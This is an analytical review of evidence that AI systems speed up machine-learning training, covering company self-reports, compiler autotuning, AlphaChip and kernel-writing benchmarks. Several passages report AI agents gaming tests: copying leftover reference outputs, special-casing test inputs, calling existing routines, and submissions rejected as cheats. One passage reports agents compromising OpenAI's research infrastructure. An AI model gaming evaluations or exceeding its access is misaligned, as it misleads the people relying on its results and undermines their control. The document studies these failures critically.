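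OpenAI writes that efficiency gains "compound", apparently meaning that separate savings multiply. Its reports on GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.6 don't show whether the gains are getting larger, because of the three figures, one measures speed, one cost and one efficiency, and the models worked on different parts of the system.

### Debugging training runs

OpenAI calls GPT‑5.3‑Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions to monitor and debug the training run of the version they later released. The model tracked patterns during training, proposed fixes and built software that helped researchers see how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models. It therefore helped with its own training in the strict sense, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many days or GPU-hours it saved. The announcement says that GPT‑5.3‑Codex runs 25% faster for users, but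 this is an inference speedup, which OpenAI credits to improvements in its infrastructure without saying that the model made them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this kind of help has become routine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in a main internal support channel also became less frequent, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. The researchers presumably now ask coding agents. But fewer questions to colleagues don't prove that training runs lose less time, and more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

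Anthropic reports that a routine software upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude changed one environment setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person.

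Finding a fault sooner could easily save more training time than a faster kernel. A two-day stop would add 9% to a run as long as the first phase of Beam's training, while AlphaEvolve's tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But Anthropic estimated the working time needed to find the fault, and engineers might have reversed the upgrade and restarted the jobs long before they understood the cause. Also, most of the jobs were probably small experiments, since no company runs tens of thousands of large training runs at once.

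In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model, more reliable, but they did not speed up training. Anthropic also measures how much each new Claude model can speed up the training of a small model, in a controlled test that does not change its production systems.

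### MiniMax's research agent

MiniMax describes M2.7 as its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". An internal version of M2.7 built a harness (the software that connects a model to tools, data and memory) for the company's research. In the reinforcement learning team, a researcher discusses an idea with the resulting agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares the data, launches the experiment, reads the logs and fixes errors in the code. People step in for the important decisions.

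MiniMax says that M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of this workflow. MiniMax doesn't explain how it measured that share, and the share doesn't measure time saved. For example, if an experiment takes a day to prepare and a week to run on the GPUs, an agent that cuts the preparation to an hour shortens the whole cycle by only about 12%.

MiniMax's other figure, a 30% improvement on internal tests, comes from an experiment in which M2.7 tried to improve a model's programming performance. For more than 100 rounds without human help, M2.7 studied failures, changed the code around the model, ran tests, and kept or reversed each change. It found better sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses each token, wrote more specific working instructions, and added a check for endless loops. None of these changes made training faster. MiniMax doesn't say whether it measured the 30% on tasks that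 M2.7 had not used while making the changes, so overfitting may account for some of the improvement.

### How far self-reports can be trusted

Each of these companies built its own system, chose the baseline, measured the result and decided whether to publish it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add that the existing data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI systems do in practice. They propose metrics to track instead.

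Companies tend to publish their successes. Meta gives a training figure for only one of its more than 1,500 ranking models. None of the companies says how many attempts to speed up training failed, or what resources the searches used. Separately from its efficiency figures, OpenAI disclosed a major disruption to training caused by its agents. In July 2026 it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the container service used for training, which sharply reduced the computing time spent on reinforcement learning. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A full account of how agents affect training time would have to include this incident, even though it didn't come from kernel tuning.

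The reports also don't show what human engineers would have achieved with the same effort. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues at Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, describes a kernel designed by the company's own engineers. The kernel combines all the computation and communication of a mixture-of-experts layer, and it raised end-to-end training throughput by 41% in production. An earlier rewrite by Cursor's engineers had made the same layer 3.5 times as fast and the whole training run 1.5 times as fast. Both end-to-end gains are larger than Meta's 25%, although the models and chips are too different for a fair comparison. Sul and colleagues have published their code, so outsiders with the right hardware can time the kernel. Outsiders can't repeat Meta's or OpenAI's measurements, which depend on private models and traffic and, in Meta's case, a private chip.

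Production use does test kernels in ways that benchmarks don't. Kernel benchmarks usually contain standard operations with fixed input sizes, as *KernelEvolve* points out, while real batches and sequences vary in length. A kernel that is fast only at the benchmark's sizes would lose its advantage in production. Meta uses KernelEvolve on code that handles trillions of inference requests a day, so a serious error would probably show up quickly. Meta and OpenAI also pay for their own hardware, so they have a reason to remove a kernel that doesn't save money.

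This test is weaker for training. A kernel that computes slightly wrong gradients may let the run finish but produce a somewhat worse model, and engineers might never notice without a second run for comparison. Meta checks that each kernel's output matches the reference version's bit for bit, which reduces this risk if the test inputs resemble the real ones. But Meta reports only the ads model's throughput, not whether its predictions stayed as accurate.

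## Compilers and chip-design tools tuned by machine learning

Google and others were using machine learning to speed up training software years before language models could write useful kernels. Google has automatically tuned its XLA compiler in production for more than five years and has used reinforcement learning to lay out parts of several generations of TPUs. Nearly all of this work belongs to the broad case, because the models being trained are not used to do the tuning.

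### How autotuning works

An autotuner starts with settings that all produce essentially the same result at different speeds. For a single XLA kernel, the compiler may allow from 2 to 500,000 tile sizes, according to *A Learned Performance Model for Tensor Processing Units* (Kaufman, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2020). A search procedure picks candidates, and the autotuner compiles each one, runs it on the chip and records the time. Because chip time is expensive, many autotuners use a cost model to predict how fast candidates will run, then measure only the most promising ones.

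Suppose a kernel has 10,000 possible configurations, and compiling and timing one takes 2 seconds. Testing all of them would take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. A cost model that scores 1,000 configurations per second can rank them all in 10 seconds. The autotuner measures the top 50 in another 100 seconds and keeps the fastest. The whole search takes 110 seconds, which is about 180 times as fast as testing every configuration.

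The best configuration may not be among the 50. If it takes 100 microseconds and the best of the 50 takes 102, the kernel runs 2% slower than it could. The cost model doesn't have to predict run times accurately, as long as it ranks at least one very good configuration near the top. Choosing at random would be much worse, because 50 random picks would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the best 100 configurations and a 5% chance of including at least one of the best 10.

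A cost model also needs measurements to learn from. Kaufman and colleagues collected 25 million for tile sizes alone, using 50 machines for up to 30 minutes per kernel. Collecting this much data is only worthwhile if the model helps to tune many kernels.

### AutoTVM and Ansor

TVM is an open-source compiler for neural networks. *Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) introduced AutoTVM, TVM's first learned autotuner. In each round of its search, AutoTVM looks for configurations that its cost model predicts will be fast, measures a batch of them along with a few random ones, and retrains the model on the results. On an Nvidia GPU, it found kernels twice as fast as those from random search. Complete networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as with existing frameworks.

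AutoTVM could only fill in the numbers in a template that a person had written for each operation, and TVM's templates had grown to more than 15,000 lines of code. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaced the templates with general rules that generate a program's structure. Evolutionary search, guided by a cost model, then improves the complete programs. These ran up to 3.8 times as fast as programs from earlier systems on an Intel CPU, 2.6 times as fast on an ARM CPU and 1.7 times as fast on an Nvidia GPU.

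None of these figures is evidence of faster training. *A Flexible Approach to Autotuning Multi-Pass Machine Learning Compilers* (Phothilimthana, Sabne and colleagues, 2021) points out that AutoTVM, Ansor and similar systems were tested only on inference. Programs for training can have up to 100 times as many operations as inference programs. The tests also mostly used vendor libraries optimized for training as baselines, which probably made the inference gains look larger.

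The search has become much more efficient. Ansor could match an earlier system's results in about a tenth of the search time, and *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) describes a method that matches Ansor with a tenth of the measurements.

### Google's XLA compiler

Kaufman and colleagues wanted to replace a formula that Google's engineers had written to choose tile sizes in XLA. Their cost model represents a kernel as a graph of operations linked by data flow. A neural network combines the description of each operation with those of its neighbours and produces a single score for the kernel. They trained it to rank tile sizes rather than predict run times. In one comparison, this reduced the average loss caused by choosing the wrong size from 17.7% to 6.8%.

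The final version of the learned model was only slightly better than the engineers' formula. On eight test programs, its choices ran 3.7% slower than the best tile sizes, compared with 6.1% for the formula. On programs picked to be unlike the training data, the model's choices ran 6.3% slower than the best, compared with 2.3% for the formula. When an autotuner measured the top ten choices from each, the resulting programs were within 1 to 3% of each other in speed.

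The learned model was far more useful for operator fusion, the decision about which operations to merge into one kernel, because XLA had no precise formula for it. Its run-time predictions were off by 4.5% on average, compared with 31.1% for an adapted version of the tile-size formula. By replacing measurements, it also cut the TPU time needed for a search from ten minutes to one without making the resulting program slower.

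Phothilimthana and colleagues built a broader autotuner, XTAT, which adjusts tile sizes, fusion, the layout of data in memory and several compiler flags. Across 150 of Google's models, it made programs 5% faster on average. The largest speedup was 2.4 times, for an inference model, and only 43 models gained 5% or more. Among training programs, a recommendation model gained 14%, two image-recognition models gained 13% and 11%, and a few versions of ResNet, an older image classifier, gained 7%.

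The 5% average may understate what autotuning can do, because Google's engineers had been improving XLA on these same 150 models for years. On heavily used programs outside the set, XTAT's average was about 15%. *TpuGraphs* (2023), which introduced a dataset for training cost models, reports that daily tuning of tile sizes saved only about 2% of computing time across all of Google's TPUs, including time spent on inference.

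### Tuning most of Google's training jobs

XTAT is now part of CATWILD, a system that tunes Google's largest TPU training jobs every day without engineers having to request it. *CATWILD* (Cano, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system profiles running jobs to find the programs that use the most chip time, tunes them separately, and stores the best settings. The compiler looks up those settings the next time it compiles the same program.

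Running every candidate on thousands of chips would cost too much, so CATWILD runs the program on a single TPU with the communication between chips removed. Learned models then estimate how long the communication would have taken. On four types of accelerator, the predicted run times were off by an average of 2 to 4.8%.

Tuning compiler flags for a whole program speeds it up by an average of 5 to 15% over XLA's defaults, and tuning tile sizes speeds up single operations by 10 to 25%. The flags account for about 80% of the chips saved, because a faster operation helps only in proportion to its share of the program. The gains from flags are predictions. Cano and colleagues checked the predictor against full-scale runs of a few dozen models, but they don't report the time saved on any complete training run.

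CATWILD produces settings for jobs that use about 70% of Google's TPU training time. If all these jobs used the settings and ran 5 to 15% faster, Google would save about 3 to 9% of its training time. The real figure must be lower because many jobs never use the settings, but Cano and colleagues don't publish it. They estimate that the savings are 8 to 30 times the cost of tuning.

The paper doesn't mention Gemini, so even the upper end of that range is weak evidence about it. Jobs that account for another 20% of training time have opted out, mostly because their owners worry about numerical stability. Small rounding differences between tile sizes can build up. In one case, a single change reduced accuracy by 2%, and four such changes together reduced it by 20%. CATWILD compares each tuned program's outputs with those of the default version, but some errors appear only with particular inputs.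 Engineers have had to return to an earlier checkpoint after finding a problem during training. For the most critical models, the owners test the proposed settings themselves before using them.

### CompileIQ, and whether agents still need a compiler

In *Extract More Kernel Performance with NVIDIA CompileIQ Auto-Tuning* (May 2026), NVIDIA introduced a similar tool for its GPUs. CompileIQ changes internal compiler settings that programmers normally can't reach, such as those for register allocation and instruction order. It finds good settings by evolutionary search. One example runs 20 generations of 32 candidates each, which takes at most 640 measurements. The search can also balance speed against power use or compile time.

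Meta reportedly saw gains of up to 15% on kernels from the TritonBench benchmark and on kernels written in Helion, a programming language for GPUs. This is weak evidence about training, because the figure comes from an AI-generated summary in NVIDIA's announcement, which cites a conference talk and gives only the best case, with no average. The announcement's main argument also concerns inference, where matrix multiplication and attention account for more than 90% of the computing.

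CompileIQ assumes that a compiler will turn the programmer's code into instructions, but coding agents could write the low-level code themselves. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026), who works at Meta, asks whether these agents still need a compiler and compares two answers from November 2026.

TVM's developers think agents need the infrastructure around a compiler even if they optimize programs themselves. Each step of an agent's search costs money, so shared tools that quickly reject incorrect programs are helpful. The developers have built checkers for memory access and synchronization, and have described their intermediate representation (the form a program takes between source code and machine instructions) in the proof language Lean. They imagine that the compiler may eventually stop compiling anything but still help agents analyse and verify programs. Their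 new system, TIRx, is for kernels written by both experts and agents, according to Apache TVM's *Overview*, and it deliberately leaves out the automatic optimizations of older compilers.

While building an agent-based compiler for inference, Together, a company that sells AI computing, found that agents with full access to the source code produced faster programs than agents that worked through an intermediate representation, even though they spent about 20% of their time reading the code. The representation could not express some of the optimizations. Expert help sometimes made the results worse. Access to a library of knowledge reduced the speedup by 25 to 31% in the same amount of time, and starting from expert strategies did worse than asking for the fastest possible forward pass.

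The two sides' methods overlap. Before its agents start work, Together still uses a cost model to narrow down the ways of splitting a model across chips, much as AutoTVM used one for kernels in 2018. Both sides also rely on automatic checks. They disagree about how much structure to impose on the agents, and the answer may change as agents improve. Barber notes that the expert aids that failed at Together looked like best practice about six months earlier, and he declines to say which side is right. Together's results also come from inference, so they don't settle what works best for training.

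### AlphaChip and the design of TPUs

AlphaChip, described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), uses a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to arrange the large components of a chip block, mostly memory. The network places them one at a time, and a conventional method then places the much smaller logic cells. The reward depends on estimates of total wire length and of how crowded the wires and components are. The paper reports that the method produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area.

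Google DeepMind named the method AlphaChip in 2024 and said it had helped lay out three generations of TPU. AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in v5e, using 3.2% less wire than the human experts' layouts, 15 blocks in v5p, using 4.5% less, and 25 in Trillium, using 6.2% less. Shorter wires can reduce power use and delay, but Google has not said how much faster the chips train a model as a result.

Other researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning was responsible for the results. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt missing parts of Google's published code and tested it on public designs. Simulated annealing, a much older search method, and a commercial tool usually did better than Google's method. Igor Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argued that the original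 baselines were too weak and that Google had withheld the data needed to reproduce its results.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 test wasn't a fair reproduction. It skipped pre-training, in which the network practises on other chip blocks, and used far less computing power. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated it and issued an addendum in 2024 but didn't retract it.

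The objection about pre-training is serious, because learning from earlier blocks is the method's main advantage over simulated annealing. But Google's training blocks are secret, so outsiders could not have repeated that step exactly. Google later released a pre-trained network, which makes a fairer test possible. The use of AlphaChip in three TPU generations is good evidence that its layouts are usable, but it doesn't show whether a strong conventional tool, given the same time and computing power, would have produced equally good ones.

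### Does one round of tuning help the next?

Tuning makes later searches quicker. In AutoTVM, measurements from earlier workloads made a new search 2 to 10 times as fast. XTAT's cost model let Google tune 20 times as many kernels per day. Cano and colleagues trained simple models on old tuning results to find which compiler flags mattered. Removing the other flags shrank the search space by a factor of up to 80,000 on some chips.

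Gains in program speed don't grow in the same way. When an autotuner finds a much better setting, Google's engineers sometimes build the discovery into XLA's defaults. In one example from slides by Cano, better prefetching, which loads data before the chip needs it, made a program 2.8 times as fast. A better default helps every program it suits, including ones that nobody has tuned, but it leaves less for the next search to find. CATWILD's average gains from flag tuning were smaller on two recent accelerators because XLA's own cost models already suited them better.

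Some of the work only preserves earlier gains. Compiler changes can make tuned settings obsolete, and 20 to 60% of the tuned flag settings in use on a typical day had been updated by CATWILD to keep them valid. New accelerators require new measurements, and Google's mix of chips changed substantially within two years. A speedup is therefore mostly a one-time gain for a particular chip and workload, although finding the next one may take fewer resources.

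AlphaChip's wire savings grew over three TPU generations, which looks more like compounding, since the network can learn from each new set of blocks. But the three generations contained different blocks, and the later ones may have been harder for human designers to lay out well. A fair test would run the older and newer versions of AlphaChip on the same blocks.

Faster training also does little for the tuners themselves. Kaufman and colleagues trained their cost model on a single machine, so speeding up runs on thousands of chips would hardly have improved it. That changes when a large language model works on the compiler. OpenAI has used Codex to remove automatic optimizations from its Triton compiler, according to a conference talk that Barber describes. The aim was to make the compiler more predictable, so that a small edit to a kernel no longer has large side effects. This could make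 later searches by Codex easier, but Barber reports no measurement of this.

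## Experiments in which models write accelerator kernels

Company reports rarely give enough detail for outsiders to check a speedup. Controlled experiments are easier to check, because researchers publish the tasks, the results and usually the code. Nearly all experiments on kernel writing have the same four steps:

1. Researchers supply a reference program, usually a few lines of PyTorch that carry out an operation correctly.
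2. A language model writes a kernel to replace it.
3. A test runs both programs on random inputs and compares the outputs. It allows small differences in rounding.
4. If the outputs agree, a timer runs both programs repeatedly. The speedup is the reference program's time divided by the kernel's time.

### KernelBench and METR's measurement

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned this procedure into a benchmark of 250 tasks. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation, another hundred of a short sequence of operations that one kernel could fuse, and fifty of a complete model such as the image classifier AlexNet. To be correct, a kernel's output has to match the reference output on five random inputs. The main measure is the share of tasks on which the kernel a model writes is correct and faster than PyTorch, so a few very fast kernels can't make up for many failures.

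The models of early 2025 did poorly. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o1 beat PyTorch on 10% of the single operations, 24% of the sequences and 12% of the complete models. Many kernels failed to compile or crashed, and others returned wrong numbers. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the models had too few examples to learn from, since CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs, made up 0.073% of a popular collection of training code.

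DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch on 4% of the sequences with one attempt and on 37% with a hundred, but it never solved any of a set of 34 convolution tasks. Feedback from the compiler and from timing tools raised the success rate from 12% to 43% on the first group of tasks, from 36% to 72% on the second, and from 12% to 18% on the third.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, repeated the experiment in February 2025 with a stronger agent. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) treats kernel writing as one bottleneck in AI development that automation could remove. According to *AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, a summary of the study, METR removed 45 poor tasks and added 14 based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. The agent made many attempts in parallel, using o3-mini and other models, and achieved an average speedup of 1.81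 times for about $20 per task.

Some of the removed tasks had answers that didn't depend on the input. One type took the mean of a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Since these probabilities add up to 1, their mean is always 1 divided by how many there are, so a program can pass the test by returning that constant without computing the softmax.

Other tasks were too small to time well. PyTorch finished one activation function in 0.013 milliseconds, so the fixed time it takes to start a kernel could easily hide differences in kernel quality. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the inputs until the same operation took 6.97 milliseconds.

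Scores on the benchmark then rose quickly. According to Yu and colleagues, CUDA Agent, a system trained by reinforcement learning, beat PyTorch on 99% of the single operations. By then, however, it was clear that a system could score well without writing a good kernel.

### How a speedup can be false

The best-known false speedup was reported in the same month as METR's study. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, said that some kernels written by its agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, ran up to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Outsiders examined the code, and on 20 February a user of X wrote that the agent had achieved this by "hacking the eval script". *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to reused memory. The test had left the reference program's answer in memory, where a kernel could copy it instead of computing its own. Sakana acknowledged the flaw, tightened its evaluation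 and revised its claims. In a later comparison in *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the AI CUDA Engineer solved 82% of KernelBench's sequences, with an average speedup of 1.36 times.

A test can also be too easy. KernelBench draws its random inputs from the range between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, so it doesn't change these inputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 had written a kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had the shape used in the test. The kernel passed with a speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues therefore added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1.

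They also corrected the baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, which PyTorch can use for 32-bit numbers in a slightly less precise mode called TF32. The programmer has to switch this mode on with a single command, and KernelBench had left it off. A model's kernel could therefore run much faster than PyTorch just by using these units. Switching TF32 on made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

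The two corrections reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88 times, so its kernels took about 14% longer than PyTorch's. (The averages are geometric means, so a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out.) With both corrections, none of the seven models tested averaged above 1 on any of the three groups of tasks. Most of the drop came from switching on TF32 in the baseline. On the sequences, this reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88 times, and the hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85.

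The corrected results still show progress since 2025. GPT-5.5 beat the stronger baseline on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the sequences and 32% of the complete models. These shares are two to five times those o1 achieved against the weaker baseline. Some of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five kernels. But their models got no feedback, which agents normally have. An engineer would also keep PyTorch's version wherever it is faster, so a model with an average speedup below 1 can still speed up a program.

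Lower precision is another source of false speedups, because it makes a kernel faster and a loose correctness test won't detect the lost accuracy. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system for automated research and engineering, tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 to meet production requirements. Under the looser limit, a kernel that returned 1.009 instead of 1 would pass. Lower precision is a legitimate way to speed up training, but the baseline should then use it too.

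Researchers disagree about whether to test a kernel on input shapes other than those it was written for. Zhang and colleagues don't vary the shapes, because writing a kernel for one particular shape is a normal optimization. Qu and colleagues test other shapes and reject kernels that fail on them. The better rule depends on how the kernel will be used. A large training run often repeats the same few shapes millions of times, so a specialized kernel suits it well, but a library kernel has to handle whatever shapes its users need.

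### Kernels measured against the hardware limit

Nvidia's benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reduces the dependence on a software baseline. It has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models and compares each kernel with the shortest time in which the chip could possibly do the work. If B is the baseline's time, K the kernel's time and L the hardware limit, then

score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 10, a kernel that takes 25 microseconds is four times as fast as the baseline and scores 90/(15 + 90) = 0.86. Doubling its speed raises the score only to 0.97.

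Nvidia's own agent reached a median score of 0.732. The benchmark also includes defences against cheating. Qu and colleagues report that Nvidia rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions as cheats.

Qu and colleagues at Amazon used the benchmark for the largest published search of this kind. By 11 November 2026, their system, CompoundingKernel, had produced a kernel that passed the tests on Nvidia's site for each of the 235 problems. On the 209 problems in the three public rankings they entered, the kernels were 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline, with a median of 3.78. The gains were spread widely, although 21 kernels were less than 1.5 times as fast as the baseline and two were slower than it.

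Nvidia hasn't released the code for the baseline, which is about 2.1 times as fast as PyTorch's standard compiler. Nearly the same set of kernels showed an 11.2-times speedup over that compiler on Amazon's own GPUs, which have a faster clock.

CompoundingKernel resembles AlphaEvolve, except that a language model rather than a fixed rule decides what to try next. For each problem, one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 reads an archive of all the correct kernels found so far, picks one as a starting point and suggests a change. Other copies write the new kernels and time them on Nvidia B200 GPUs. More than a thousand agents worked at once. They could read programming manuals and the web but saw no reference kernels or official scores.

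Like AlphaEvolve's database, the archive keeps slow kernels as well as fast ones. On one problem, the search had reached 9.71 times the baseline's speed when an agent rewrote the attention operation for the B200's newest instructions. The first version ran at only 1.52 times the baseline's speed. Another agent found the cause of the slowdown, and a third combined the new attention code with the best kernel so far, raising the speedup to 13.97 times. The search eventually reached 27.36 times.

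Adding more agents did not necessarily speed up progress. Early in the run, every GPU had about five requests waiting, yet the GPUs were busy only about 13% of the time. Each agent reserved a GPU while its code was still compiling on a CPU. After Qu and colleagues stopped reserving GPUs during compilation and made several other changes, the number of kernels evaluated per hour rose by a factor of 3.6.

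In a separate comparison, Qu and colleagues replaced the model that directs the search with a fixed formula. The model-directed search did better on 35 of 38 problems when both had equal time, but on only 15 when both had an equal number of attempts. Its advantage came from making 2.4 times as many correct attempts. They conclude that the rate of reliable measurements limits the search, although they have not tested this directly by varying the number of agents.

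The first 2% of the candidates produced 81% of the total improvement in score. The score flattens near the limit, so this figure somewhat exaggerates how quickly the gains shrank. Even so, the search made most of its progress early and spent most of its effort on small improvements.

"Compounding" in the system's name means that each attempt builds on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed the same throughout, and Qu and colleagues report no training run that used the kernels. They next plan to put the kernels into software that serves models to users, where they expect a smaller gain because such software already contains well-tuned kernels.

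### A benchmark built from production traffic

A benchmark from Alibaba, *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports much less favourable results. It covers 30 operations with 440 input shapes and weights each operation by its share of the computing time measured on inference clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. One attention operation has 36% of the weight, so a perfect kernel for a rare operation hardly affects the result.

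Yang and colleagues also calculate a hardware limit for each task, which is the longer of the minimum time the chip needs to do the arithmetic and the minimum time it needs to move the data. If an operation needs at least 20 microseconds for arithmetic and 50 for data movement, a kernel that takes 500 microseconds runs at 10% of the maximum possible speed.

The best of six agents, GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the limit on the weighted average, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 5.9%. On the median operation, their kernels were 3.06 and 2.29 times as fast as those from PyTorch's compiler. But no agent matched the kernels that Alibaba was already using. On the median operation it solved, Opus 4.7 reached 0.99 times their speed and GPT-5.5 reached 0.85 times. The other four agents reached at most a third of the speed of Alibaba's kernels.

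The agents' kernels came much closer to the hardware limit on operations limited by memory traffic than on those limited by arithmetic. Opus 4.7's median was 20.7% of the limit on memory-limited operations and 0.9% on arithmetic-limited ones, where GPT-5.5's median was 7.4%. This matters for training because its large matrix multiplications are mostly limited by arithmetic.

Some agents passed the tests while writing little of the kernel code themselves. Yang and colleagues asked for code in FlyDSL, a specialised programming language, but several agents called existing PyTorch or vendor routines instead. Qwen3.7-Max gave correct answers for 84.8% of the shapes, but its own FlyDSL code accounted for only 43.8% of the running time.

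### How both results can be true

The two results, 4.40 times a baseline and 10.7% of a limit, are closer than they appear. Qu and colleagues report that perfect kernels would be about 10 times as fast as Nvidia's baseline on single operations and on sequences, and 38 times as fast on problems with very low-precision numbers. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates these limits, gives similar figures. CompoundingKernel's speedups on the three groups were 4.04, 3.62 and 9.19 times, so its kernels reached very roughly 40, 36 and 24% of the limit. Those percentages are two to four times the best result on Alibaba's benchmark, but still far below the limit.

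Several differences between the experiments could explain the rest. Qu and colleagues used a newer model and B200 GPUs, and wrote most of their kernels in CUDA. Yang and colleagues ran their test mainly on an unnamed non-Nvidia accelerator, and chose FlyDSL because the models had hardly seen it in training. Their test therefore measured both how well a model learns an unfamiliar language and how well it optimizes. Alibaba also gave attention a lot of weight, while Nvidia counted every problem equally in its average.

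The search budget was probably just as important. Yang and colleagues first tested ordinary coding agents, then built a more elaborate one that measures each kernel, restarts when it gets stuck and consults a library of expert knowledge. In a small controlled study, this agent raised a strong model's result from 28 to 42% of the limit and beat Alibaba's production kernels on both attention operations, which the same kind of model can't do in an ordinary session.

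The difference in tone comes from the baselines. Nvidia's baseline is optimized PyTorch code, whereas Alibaba's is production kernels that specialists tuned for the operations that matter most. *KLINEAGE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also used expert kernels as the baseline and gave each agent a budget of about $10 per task. Two earlier agents reached only 0.25 and 0.54 times the speed of vendor kernels. The team's own system reached 1.12 times, but it had learned its methods by taking those same kernels apart.

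Agents seem to lack expert design ideas more than programming skill. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written explanations of how experts had designed a kernel, but not the experts' code. With these explanations, GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models wrote kernels about 1.5 times as fast as those they wrote unaided. Qu and colleagues, however, found no benefit when they forced their agents to read general reference material. An explanation of the right design for the task probably helps much more than a general manual, but it is much harder to supply for an operation that no expert has optimized.

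### What changes inside a complete model

A correct kernel that is fast on its own can still slow a model down. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, an agent's kernel for a convolution layer in an image classifier was clearly faster in a separate test but made the complete model slower.

The new kernel lost its advantage inside the model because the previous layer had just produced the input, so much of it was still in fast memory, which helped the original kernel. In the separate test, both versions had to fetch their input from slow memory, and the new kernel was better at this.

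Zeng and colleagues describe two other problems. A kernel that reads past the end of its data may show no error in a test, because the neighbouring memory happens to be accessible, but then crash in the complete model. A kernel may also suit only one phase of inference. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once and then generates one token at a time, and an attention kernel written for the first phase may not help in the second.

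They solved this by accepting a kernel only if it made the complete model faster. With this rule, ten inference workloads ran on average 3.91 times as fast as in PyTorch's unoptimized mode on one type of GPU, and 6.98 times as fast on a newer type. The largest speedups, up to 33 times, came from Mamba, a type of model whose standard operations are slow in that mode. Llama-2-13B ran only 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast. The generated kernels were competitive with expert attention kernels in some settings and slower in others.

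### Small numerical errors

Qu and colleagues found an error that a standard test misses. The task was to write a kernel for the backward pass of an attention block in an image model. The fastest early kernel did its matrix multiplications with 16-bit numbers and was 5.73 times as fast as the baseline. It passed on every input shape in the official test. However, rounding errors grow with the number of terms in a sum, and some other shapes had sums long enough to push the error over the limit.

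A more precise version reduced the speedup to 4.17 times. The search continued from that version and eventually reached 15.20 times, so requiring accuracy did little to limit the final speedup. On Nvidia's site, the submitted kernel was 11.88 times as fast as the baseline.

An error can damage training even if it stays within the limit on every shape. A short test checks a single calculation, while a training run uses each result to update the weights for the next calculation. Suppose each of 10,000 updates contains an error of one part in 100,000, which would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01 or even 0.0001. Random errors would mostly cancel out, leaving a total of around 0.1%, but errors that all point the same way would add up to 10%.

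The numbers inside a model also change during training, and may move outside the range that the test's random inputs covered. On another problem, Qu and colleagues found a kernel that passed on every shape, but with extreme inputs it produced values too large for a 16-bit number to hold. They dropped the kernel and temporarily accepted a fall in speed from 1.62 times the baseline to about 0.48 times.

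Google's changes in tile size showed that small rounding differences can harm real models. Stricter tests reduce the risk but take time on the GPUs that the search needs. Qu and colleagues fully checked only about one in forty candidates, mainly those that set a new record. For a while, their evaluator also wrongly accepted kernels that had run on only some of the required inputs. The kernels are hard to check by reading, since their median length is about 7,000 lines.

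### From inference to training

Most of this evidence concerns inference. Alibaba's benchmark and the experiments by Zeng and colleagues cover only inference, and KernelBench's tasks contain only forward passes. SOL-ExecBench includes backward passes, but Qu and colleagues don't report a separate average for them. The attention block result is encouraging, but it is one example.

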